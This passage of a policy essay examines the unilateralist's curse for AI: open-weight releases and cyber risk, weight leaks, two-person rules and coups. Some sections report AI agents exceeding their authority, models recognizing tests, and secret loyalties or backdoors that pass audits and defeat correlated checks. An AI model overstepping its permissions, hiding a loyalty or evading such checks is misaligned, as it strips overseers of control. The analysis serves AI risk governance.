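The May estimate averages over the most capable open models since January 2026. Epoch AI also puts the gap in ability at 8 points on its index, the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. So even when an open model matches a four-month-old closed model, open models may take more than four months to match the best closed model available at that time.

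AISI's cyber comparison gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest could be solved by a person with some technical background, and the hardest need ten years' experience. AISI also ran the models through simulated company networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older.

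AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also have no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

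Public benchmarks of general ability may instead understate the lag. The essay *How far behind are open models* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The private results suggest that the lag is almost twice as long as the public ones indicate. If so, a lag of four months is closer to eight, and a twelve-month delay achieves about twice as much. But the people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a poor host could make an open model look worse than it is.

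The newest cyber figure, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, comes from an index that combines many security tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which describes the index, gathered about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. GLM-5.3, the best open model on the index in October, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months before its August release. That was in January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

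That is the best evidence against Uren's view. Six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, probably no open model had matched it at hacking. AISI had warned in July that it couldn't predict from its own estimate how soon open models would repeat such a jump. An average lag is a poor guide to how quickly they will match a sudden advance, and a developer is most likely to hold a model back after such an advance.

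### Who publishes weights and why

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba were the leading publishers in 2026. Some American companies also publish weights, but usually for models much weaker than their best. Google, for instance, published Gemma 4 in April while keeping its leading Gemini models closed.

By releasing their models openly, Chinese companies have given up revenue in exchange for trust, brand recognition and use around the world, according to ChinaTalk. The Chinese government has encouraged this openness. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which overtook Claude Fable 5 on a ranking for website coding. The next day, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a historic opportunity to encourage open source, though he also warned about the pace of AI, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*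 (2026).

Other countries build on these models too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Singapore's flagship model is built on Alibaba's Qwen, and that a model partly funded by the Japanese government turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. These releases give users a capable model they can host themselves, but also give China influence over what those users depend on.

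Z.ai also made a safety argument when it announced GLM-5.3 in August, saying that a world full of open software to attack needs an "open shield". The company claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports.

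### The marginal-risk reply

A developer may answer that its model adds little to what criminals can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make the most careful version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue for judging a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what already exists. OpenAI's clause on careless rivals is based on the same idea. A model that gives out dangerous information may not make anyone more dangerous if every library has the same information.

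Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes. Take criminals who break into hospitals that are slow to update their software. An analyst would:

- describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what they want;
- estimate how often they would succeed without open models;
- examine how well hospitals' existing defenses work;
- look for evidence that the release would let attackers do more;
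- ask how hard it would be for hospitals to defend against the addition;
- state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers had too little evidence to say how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse. They also found that people who disagreed about the danger had often studied different parts of the risk. Both sides can be right when one shows that a model gives harmful instructions and the other points out that attackers already have them.

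More than two years later, most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what was already available, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Developers can therefore easily claim that a model's marginal risk is low, and it is hard to check whether they are right.

How much the release of GLM-5.3 added to attackers' abilities depends heavily on the comparison. The model was close to some closed models in hacking ability, so the addition looks small if the analyst counts only ability, but those closed models come with monitoring and refusals that a published model can't keep. The addition was large compared with GLM-5.2, the open model attackers already had, because Z.ai's own model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the new model more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploiting flaws.

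Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose each new open model raises the share of attacks that succeed by two percentage points over the best model already available. Each developer can truthfully say that its release changed little, but after ten releases the share has risen by 20 points. Comparing each release with the best model available on a fixed earlier date, as well as with the latest model, would reveal the total increase.

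### Help for defenders, harm from attackers

Open models offer benefits that closed ones can't fully match. An organization can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular job and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. Outside researchers can study its internal workings, which some safety research requires. Kapoor and colleagues add that openness supports competition and spreads decisions about AI among more people.

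The July attack on Hugging Face shows how a closed developer's caution can hurt defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on American frontier models stopped those models from helping, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

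Papadatos, of the research organization SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. Epoch AI reported a demonstration in October that supports him. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. They succeeded for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

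That doesn't settle who gains more overall. Browser makers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and then the same ability to find flaws would help them. Organizations that update slowly would still be exposed.

Hackers have used open models in real attacks. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. Axios describes an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

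These cases show that attackers find such tools useful, but not how much harm the tools have added. The hackers might have carried out the same attacks with a closed model, older software or more of their own time. Closed models have also done damage, as the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. Comparing attacks before and after a major open release would give better evidence, as would finding out whether attackers had first tried closed models and failed. Almost all of the evidence also concerns hacking, so it is a poor guide to biological attacks, where a single success could be far worse.

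### Testing the worst case before publication

OpenAI tried to estimate the danger from its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. OpenAI examined what a capable attacker could turn the model into, whereas an ordinary safety test measures what a model does as shipped.

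The researchers gave gpt-oss further training to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The altered versions still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's "High" threshold in both areas. At most, they slightly increased the biological ability available from open models. These results contributed to the decision to release the model.

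This is a sensible way to judge an irreversible step. It assumes that the safeguards will fail, and it measures marginal risk against both closed and open models. A company that finds a serious danger before release can still withhold the weights, but it can't take them back if outsiders find the danger afterward.

GLM-5.3 shows why testing only the released model isn't enough. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from further training. The company writes that it hadn't expected hacking ability to develop so quickly. Anyone who tested GLM-5.2 only as released in June would have missed how much more capable its base model could become by August with further training. Most attackers couldn't afford training on that scale, but some governments could.

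OpenAI's method has the same weakness in a milder form, because its researchers could find only what their own training methods brought out. Later methods may bring out more after the weights are public. OpenAI also evaluated its own model, and in only two areas. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that testing has become harder because frontier models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. It recommends outside audits and continued monitoring, with the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

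The gpt-oss decision was also relatively easy. Epoch AI's index gives the larger gpt-oss model 140.8 points, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, has 150. A model well behind the frontier is likely to pass a comparison with existing models. It would be a harder test of the method if a developer used it on a model that was ahead of every other open model and had cost a great deal to train.

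### What could reach a foreign publisher

A careful American developer can't make a Chinese one run these tests, and neither a merger of American companies nor American licensing would cover Chinese publishers. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the US government's voluntary review of advanced models leaves out even American open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials could include them later if their abilities jump.

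Washington has more influence over American customers. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reported that in November officials were considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The rule could reduce the publishers' business, but a criminal would have no reason to comply. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes competing with Chinese publishers instead. It would exempt American developers from antitrust law so they could cooperate on security, in return for regularly publishing capable models that had passed independent risk tests. That might draw users to better-tested models, but the others would remain available.

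Norms can spread across borders, and there are signs that Chinese developers are becoming more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models before releasing them in November, while Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models would soon be able to do real harm. But the changes followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI that can attack important systems, so they may owe more to official pressure than to a shared norm. Every capable publisher would also have to follow such a norm, because a single open-weight release can make a dangerous model widely available.

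Staged release requires less restraint from a developer. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, tested the model's security and gave selected partners early access. If the extra testing is as informative as the company's first judgment and independent of it, it acts as a second judgment and roughly halves the chance of taking a step worth −1. Early access also gives defenders a head start. But two weeks is little time for a hospital or government office to prepare, and the weights still can't be recalled once they are released. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this approach with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organizations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

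China's government could stop a release by a company under its control. In October it proposed requiring licenses to export the weights and other core technology of certain large models. The rule would apply to any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk found that by 20 October no Chinese model had reached the computing threshold and only four had reached the size threshold.

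These thresholds are a poor measure of danger. GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, has only 320 billion parameters, though the ranking rule or separate limits on AI that finds security flaws could still cover it. The proposal also exempts technology that is already public. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says that "automatic authorization" may be available for open-source technology. Depending on how officials apply these provisions, the law could block a dangerous release or approve nearly all of them. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect.

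Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal in early December, though companies have had to register such exports since 16 October. Beijing's aims also differ from those of a safety regulator. ChinaTalk thinks the limits on frontier models mainly protect Chinese intellectual property. A government with that aim might restrict a valuable but harmless model and allow a dangerous one that rivals could already copy.

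An agreement between states could set a common limit on what developers may publish. It would be easier to verify than an agreement to slow training, because anyone can see when a company publishes weights, whereas a training run can stay hidden. Published weights can't be recalled, however, so the agreement would also have to give governments a way to test models before publication. Governments already have some experience of joint testing. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American institutes evaluated Kimi K3 together and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

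## Unilateral action inside a single consolidated project

States could agree to go beyond common rules and place all frontier development in one consolidated project. Companies could then no longer start a training run or release a model on their own. But the formula for the unilateralist's curse includes everyone who can act alone, whether they work for rival companies or in the same office. A merger makes a harmful action less likely only if it reduces the number of people or systems able to take it, or the chance that each will do so.

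The table gives the probable effects of merging four frontier developers into one national project.

| Who could act alone | How many could act | How likely each is to act |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the project | Falls from four to one | Falls if rivalry was the motive, but may rise if nobody can expose misuse |
| Government above it | Unchanged | Depends on whether it needs one willing company or all of them |
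| Team inside the project | Little change | Falls if teams don't race one another |
| Employee who leaks | Falls only if fewer people get access | Little change |
| Spy | Falls only if fewer people get access | Rises, because the prize is bigger |
| AI agent with wide permissions | Depends on how many agents get access | Little change |

The clearest gain from a merger is that one head replaces four. The remaining head can still misjudge a risk but has no domestic competitor to beat. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the analysis that the urn argument responded to, cautions that teams within a single project may still race one another. After a merger, many teams could also still start a training run or give a new model wide permissions. Central control of computing power would restrain them, but a separate company can impose the same control on its own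 teams.

Whether a merger makes it easier for the government to act unilaterally depends on the action. If the government wants a cyberweapon that any one of four companies could build, merging them reduces its chances of finding a willing partner from four to one. If it wants control of all advanced AI, a merger helps, because it has to win over or coerce one company instead of four. An international project would put several governments in charge, but the country that hosts the data centers could still seize them.

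### Twenty people with access to the weights

An employee who can copy a model's weights can publish them or give them to someone else. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organization because anyone who steals them can use the model almost without restraint. Some leaks serve the public, but nobody controls who uses the weights once they are out.

Suppose twenty people in a project could each release the weights alone, and each has a 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them releases the weights is 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5% a year. Over five years, it is 39%. The 0.5% is an illustration, since nobody knows the true rate.

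The project could adopt a two-person rule, under which nobody can copy the weights unless a second authorized person takes part. The chance that at least two of the twenty are willing in the same year is

1 − 0.995^20 − 20 × 0.005 × 0.995^19 = 0.45%

The first subtraction removes the years in which nobody is willing, and the second removes the years with exactly one willing person. The real risk would be lower still, because two willing people would also have to find each other.

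The next table compares four separate companies, each with twenty such people, with a merged project that has either eighty or twenty.

| Arrangement | Anyone can release the weights | Two people must act together |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, twenty people each | 33.0% | 1.8% |
| One project, eighty people | 33.0% | 6.1% |
| One project, twenty people | 9.5% | 0.45% |

A merger reduces this risk only if it reduces the number of people with access. If all eighty people keep access and the project has a two-person rule, merging makes a leak more likely, because a willing person has 79 possible accomplices instead of 19. One project with twenty people and a two-person rule is the safest arrangement, but most of that safety comes from the rule. Four separate companies that each have the rule face a much lower risk than a merged project without it.

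The two-person rule is much weaker if people collude. Suppose that in years when exactly one person is willing, that person has a 10% chance of persuading a colleague to help. The annual risk then rises from 0.45% to about 1.4%. Colleagues who share a grievance or a political cause may be easier to persuade. But a colleague may also report the request, so the rule probably deters some people from trying.

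A shared superior can get around the rule without persuading anyone. If one executive can order any two of the twenty to release the weights, and has the same 0.5% chance of wanting to, the total chance of a release rises to about 0.9%. Requiring three or four people to act together wouldn't bring it below 0.5%, because the executive could order them all.

American nuclear launch procedures protect against a rogue officer but not against a mistaken president. Two officers in a launch center must turn their keys together to launch a land-based missile, so neither can do it alone. But both obey the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

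An AI project could give the second key to someone who answers to a different institution. Separate developers might hold keys to one another's most dangerous models, if they could overcome their fear of losing secrets. A consolidated project would have no other developer to hold its second key, so it would need an outside body that neither its head nor its government could overrule.

### Secrets that people carry in their heads

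Two-person rules work for things that a project can lock up, such as model weights, which it can keep on a few secured servers. A more recent RAND report explains that algorithmic insights (knowledge of how to build better models) are harder to protect because they exist in code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

The Manhattan Project had the same problem. Its laboratory at Los Alamos was a closed site under military control, where censors read the mail. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British team in 1944, nevertheless gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He had learned the design through his own work, so a two-person rule wouldn't have stopped him. Another physicist, Theodore Hall, separately passed on information about the same bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.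 Historians disagree about how much time the spying saved, but a common estimate is a year or two.

Thousands of people worked at Los Alamos and very few of them spied, which fits the worked example. A project can be right to trust almost all of its staff and still lose its secrets if enough people know them. Fuchs was a committed communist who believed he was doing right by helping a wartime ally, so he resembles a sincere unilateralist who judges the common good differently from everyone else.

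Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and the comparison with Fuchs does fail in an important way. The Soviet Union still needed plutonium and large factories to use what Fuchs gave it. A thief with AI insights would similarly need a great deal of computing power, but a thief with finished weights would need much less. A leak of weights could therefore give a dangerous capability to many more actors than Fuchs's leak did.

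Recent cases at AI companies also involve information rather than weights. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) reports that he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that connects thousands of them. He uploaded them to a personal account over almost a year while still employed at Google.

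In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. No court has yet decided whether he is guilty, but if the charge is true, the case illustrates RAND's point, because a recorder can capture an insight as people discuss it.

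Many people at OpenAI seem to have had access to sensitive information. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the company, who say that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The volume of code made it hard to search, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replies that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores and that the shared code doesn't include the weights.

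Forethought distinguishes two kinds of security exposure. One grows with the number of projects, since each needs its own security system, so merging projects reduces it. The other grows with the number of people and buildings, so a large enough merged project could be more exposed than the companies it replaced. The merged project could probably use the best government security, but governments could also provide or require such security for separate companies.

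A single project would also be a more tempting target. If spies tried harder and doubled each insider's annual chance of releasing the weights to 1%, the risk with twenty people would rise from 9.5% to 18.2%. With a two-person rule, the risk would almost quadruple, from 0.45% to 1.7%, because both people would be easier to recruit. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources for a difficult attack and would have a stronger motive to attempt one.

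The best security argument for merging is that rivalry makes companies careless. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, ending the race between American companies would leave more time for protection. But a company can also change its priorities while competing. One of The Indian Express' sources says OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

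A merged project would also need suppliers and outside contractors. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The article is a secondary account, so its details are uncertain. But a list of people able to act alone should include those who work for suppliers and contractors.

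### AI agents with an employee's permissions

An AI agent that can read a project's code, run experiments and move files has much of the access that makes an employee dangerous. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a model working inside a government agency can pose the same risks as a disloyal official if it has goals its makers didn't intend, and that agencies haven't adapted their insider-risk programs to this. Those programs can use background checks and the fear of prison, which are of little use with a model. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents exceeded their authority in 2026.

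After a merger, the number of agents that can take a dangerous step would still depend on how many get permission to copy weights, change training code or reach the internet. A merged project would control the computing power of all four companies, so it could run more agents than any of them does now.

Twenty agents also differ from twenty employees because they may all be copies of one model. If they share every flaw and have a 0.5% chance of a failure that makes them release the weights, the chance of a release is 0.5% for the whole group, compared with 9.5% for twenty independent people who each have a 0.5% chance. But requiring two agents to act together doesn't reduce the group's risk, because whatever makes one copy go wrong makes the other approve. The failure would also affect all twenty at once, leaving no sound copy to report it.

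A human second key-holder would be more independent, provided that person understood what the agent was asking to do. A different model could also check the agent. If there were many developers, that model could come from a competitor, though models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. A consolidated project would have to develop a second model with different data and methods, which would be expensive, and its managers might be tempted to spend the money on the first model instead.

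IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would explain why that use is safe, and the developer would confidentially send regulators its indicators of insider threats. In a merged project, this would help only if the regulator were independent of the project. If a government ran the project, the regulator and the project's head might answer to the same minister, so one person could again bypass the check.

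### Using the project's AI to seize power

The worst unilateral step by an insider may be to use the AI to take control of a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (*AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025) argue that advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to do this in an established democracy. Coups have traditionally needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them could stop one by refusing. AI systems that do their work could remove that need.

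The paper describes three routes to power. In the first, a head of government or military leader replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. In the second, someone in charge of an AI project builds in a secret loyalty, so that the systems appear to serve everyone but act for that person when it matters. Military robots with such a loyalty could pass their security tests and then carry out a coup once deployed. In the third, a few officials or executives keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to gain power through planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

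Secret loyalties matter most for the question of merging, because a single technically skilled person might be able to install one. *AI Integrity* (2026) treats them as more sophisticated than two other ways of tampering with a model, sabotage and basic backdoors. Sabotage makes the model perform worse, so ordinary performance tests can reveal it. A basic backdoor makes the model misbehave when it encounters a trigger phrase, and the model can pass any test that doesn't contain the phrase. Developers can already build such backdoors, and there is some evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor.

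A secret loyalty could also outlast the person's direct access to the project. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a model with such a loyalty might pass it on to later models.

Four developers have more leaders who might try this than one project has, so a merger probably reduces the number of attempts. If each head is equally likely to try, the number falls to a quarter, and the merger raises the total danger only if each attempt becomes more than four times as likely to succeed. That is possible, since Forethought points out that fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose a secret loyalty, and the systems that carried it would face no rival AI of similar power.

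Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties so that no small group has exclusive access. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

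A consolidated project can adopt most of these measures, but it makes the last one impossible at the frontier. If the army, the police and the courts all use models from one project, a single hidden loyalty could compromise all of them. Audits would also have to rely on people the project hadn't trained or paid, who would become scarcer over time. Forethought adds that checks on a single project would be a matter of policy, so leaders could abandon them more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

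A board that can dismiss the project's head is another possible check. In November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

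A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it, so this was not a clear case of a board trying to stop a dangerous step. But it shows that a legal right to remove a leader may have little effect when employees and investors support that leader.

Employees of a consolidated project would have no competing frontier developer to join, so they would have less power to bring back a leader the board had dismissed for good reason or to resist a bad leader the board supported. If AI agents did most of the work, the leader might not need the employees. The board's decision would then have an effect only if the board, or someone loyal to it, controlled the agents' permissions.

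### When every partner has a veto

The physicist Joseph Rotblat objected to the Manhattan Project from inside but could not stop it. Bostrom and colleagues describe how, in 1939, he realized that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first told nobody. After war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later joined the work at Los Alamos but came to think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. He left in late 1944, and the work continued.

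A cautious member of a merged project can usually protest only by resigning. Resigning may even make the project more reckless, because the people who remain are on average more optimistic.

Countries that joined an international project would probably ask for more than the right to leave. If each can veto a step, the most pessimistic partner decides. This is the unilateralist's curse with the sign reversed, so the chance that at least one of N partners blocks a step of value V* is

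1 − F(V*)^N

If a step is worth +1 and five partners judge it independently, they block it 57.8% of the time, which is also how often at least one of five separate developers takes a step worth −1.

In return, they approve a harmful step worth −1 only 0.01% of the time. If four votes out of five were enough, the partners would block the good step 18.1% of the time and approve the harmful one 0.28% of the time. Partners who fear a catastrophe much more than a missed benefit could reasonably prefer unanimity, but requiring only four votes would avoid most of the wrongful vetoes with a small loss of safety.

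Each partner could also correct for the reverse curse individually by vetoing only when its estimate fell below −1.13, the mirror image of the threshold for acting alone. This would cut the chance of blocking the good step to 8.0%, but it would raise the chance of the harmful step passing from 0.01% to 5.1%, which is a bad tradeoff if the harm is irreversible.

A wrongful veto does less damage if the partners can vote again. If they judged the step afresh each time, a step worth +1 would pass at least one of three votes about 81% of the time, and one worth −1 would pass only 0.03% of the time. But in practice, a partner will often object again for the same reason. Delay also does harm when the step would protect people, such as a fix for software that attackers are already exploiting.

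The most dangerous version of the rule would give every partner a veto over stopping. Suppose shutting down a training run is good, worth +1. If a shutdown requires unanimity, the run continues 57.8% of the time because at least one partner thinks the shutdown is a mistake. The partner most optimistic about the run then decides for everyone, just as under pluralism. A joint project should therefore require broad agreement to start a dangerous run but let one or two partners stop it. It would still need a rule for restarting, or one nervous partner could halt all work indefinitely.

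A partner can also use a veto out of self-interest rather than misjudgment. Bostrom and colleagues note that some UN Security Council vetoes presumably reflect national interests. A partner in an AI project could threaten a veto to obtain money or access to the models. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, but the Soviet Union rejected this. If vetoes slow a joint project enough, a partner may leave and build its own AI, restoring the rivalry the project was supposed to end.

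### How much of the risk a merger removes

The worked examples can be combined to compare a merger with other remedies. Suppose publishing a model's weights has a true value of −1, and the heads of four developers each decide once during one year whether to publish. Each company also has twenty employees who could leak the weights. The heads' decisions and the employees' leaks are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the weights get out |
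|---|---|
| Four companies, no joint rules | 66.4% |
| One project, twenty people with access | 23.9% |
| One project, with a two-person rule | 16.2% |
| Four companies, with a binding vote and two-person rules | 3.2% |

Most of the merger's benefit in this example comes from reducing the number of people who could release the model. Three heads lose the power to publish, and sixty employees lose their access to the weights. After the project adopts a two-person rule, almost all the remaining danger comes from its head, whose judgment nobody else can correct. Four companies do better if they accept a binding vote in which a tie blocks the release, because a harmful release then happens only if at least three of the four heads misjudge it.

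The result would change if one company ignored the vote, or if the heads' errors were highly correlated. It also depends on the four companies protecting their weights equally well. A merger could be better if one company refused to adopt any safeguards and the merged project would force it to.

The comparison covers a leak or release of weights, where a merger reduces the number of people with access. It doesn't cover a coup, though the merger may give the one remaining head more power to attempt one than any of the four heads had before. It also doesn't cover a government that decides to misuse the project. A two-person rule among employees protects against neither, so before the project had the most capable AI, its designers would have to decide who can refuse an order from the top.

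## When acting alone turns out well

Two-person rules, binding votes and stricter thresholds make it harder for one person or company to act alone, and they would have hindered some people whom later generations admire. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might be no better off if everyone in the past had followed the principle of conformity, because dissenters began much of what people now call progress. Their 2013 working paper gives the example of Galileo, who perhaps should have obeyed the Catholic Church under this principle and stopped arguing that the Earth goes around the Sun. They called that implication embarrassing and left Galileo out of the 2016 version.

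If acting alone has mostly done good, anyone who uses the curse to argue for restraining AI developers needs to explain why AI is different.

### Three disclosures

The Pentagon Papers were a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on it, copied it and gave most of it to the New York Times, which began publishing it in June 1971. Anyone else with access could have done the same. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most of these people thought a leak would not serve the common good, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept the papers secret. Nobody polled them, though, and some may have kept quiet out of loyalty or fear of prison.

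The leak of the Pentagon Papers seems to have turned out well. The public learned how badly the Vietnam War was going and how long officials had known it. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case against publication before the Supreme Court, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. It is less clear whether the leak shortened the war, since American troops stayed until 1973.

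The hydrogen bomb article is harder to judge. In 1979 Howard Morland, writing for The Progressive magazine, worked out the bomb's mechanism from unclassified sources and interviews. Five governments had tested such bombs by then (Bostrom and colleagues say four), and all kept the design secret. The editors believed that secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy, and that publishing the article was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb. The American government won a court order that delayed publication for about six months, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar details.

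There is no public evidence that any country used the article to build a bomb, but a government that did would probably hide it. There is also little evidence of the promised benefit, since a small group still controls nuclear policy. Even if the article did no harm, the risk may not have been worth taking.

Bostrom and colleagues write that Joseph Rotblat's disclosure "triggered" the British bomb project, which probably gives him too much credit. Other physicists were doing the same experiments, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results that spring even though the physicist Leo Szilard had asked for secrecy. Historians usually trace the British project to a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in March 1940, so Rotblat's disclosure may have changed little.

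Bostrom and colleagues think others may, like Rotblat, have kept silent at first because they saw the discovery as a threat to mankind. Germany never came close to building the bomb Rotblat feared, though he couldn't have known that. Judging the outcome would require knowing how the war and the following decades would have gone without the British work. People still disagree about whether nuclear weapons have prevented more harm than they have caused.

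### Austin's rabbits

Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in 1859 is the paper's clearest example of harm. Rabbits spread across Australia at about 100 kilometers a year and now cost its farmers an estimated $200 million annually. *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release* reports that they affect 322 threatened species.

Many other people could have released rabbits, and many had already done so. *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions* (Peacock and Abbott, 2013) lists more than 90 earlier records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing them. Most of those rabbits died out or stayed where they were. Peacock and Abbott attribute this mainly to quolls, small native predators, and think rabbits later spread from several places.

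Genetic evidence suggests that Austin's rabbits started the invasion. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) found that 57 of 62 rabbits sampled across the mainland belonged to one genetic group, which they traced to the 24 rabbits shipped to Austin from England. His rabbits had wild ancestry and were probably better at surviving outdoors than earlier imports, which were mostly domestic.

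But others seem to have shared Austin's optimism. Some settlers praised him, and he belonged to the Acclimatisation Society of Victoria, which imported foreign species. The Biodiversity Heritage Library's *If it Lives, We Want It* (2018) dates the society to 1861 and calls its ecological role devastating. Landowners would probably have approved the release if they had voted on it in 1859, so the principle of conformity would not have stopped it.

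The case fits the urn argument better. Each importer took another draw from the urn, and one eventually brought in a kind of rabbit that could spread. After seventy years of nearly harmless releases, the settlers wrongly expected later ones to be harmless too. AI developers could make the same mistake after a series of harmless releases if the next model has a new ability.

### The argument that the curse is mostly good

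Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, an essay on LessWrong, uses the authors' concession against them. Besides Ellsberg, he names four people who did good by acting alone:

- Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm in 1983.
- Oskar Schindler saved about 1,200 Jews from the Nazis.
- Ignaz Semmelweis told doctors to wash their hands.
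- Harriet Tubman led enslaved people to freedom.

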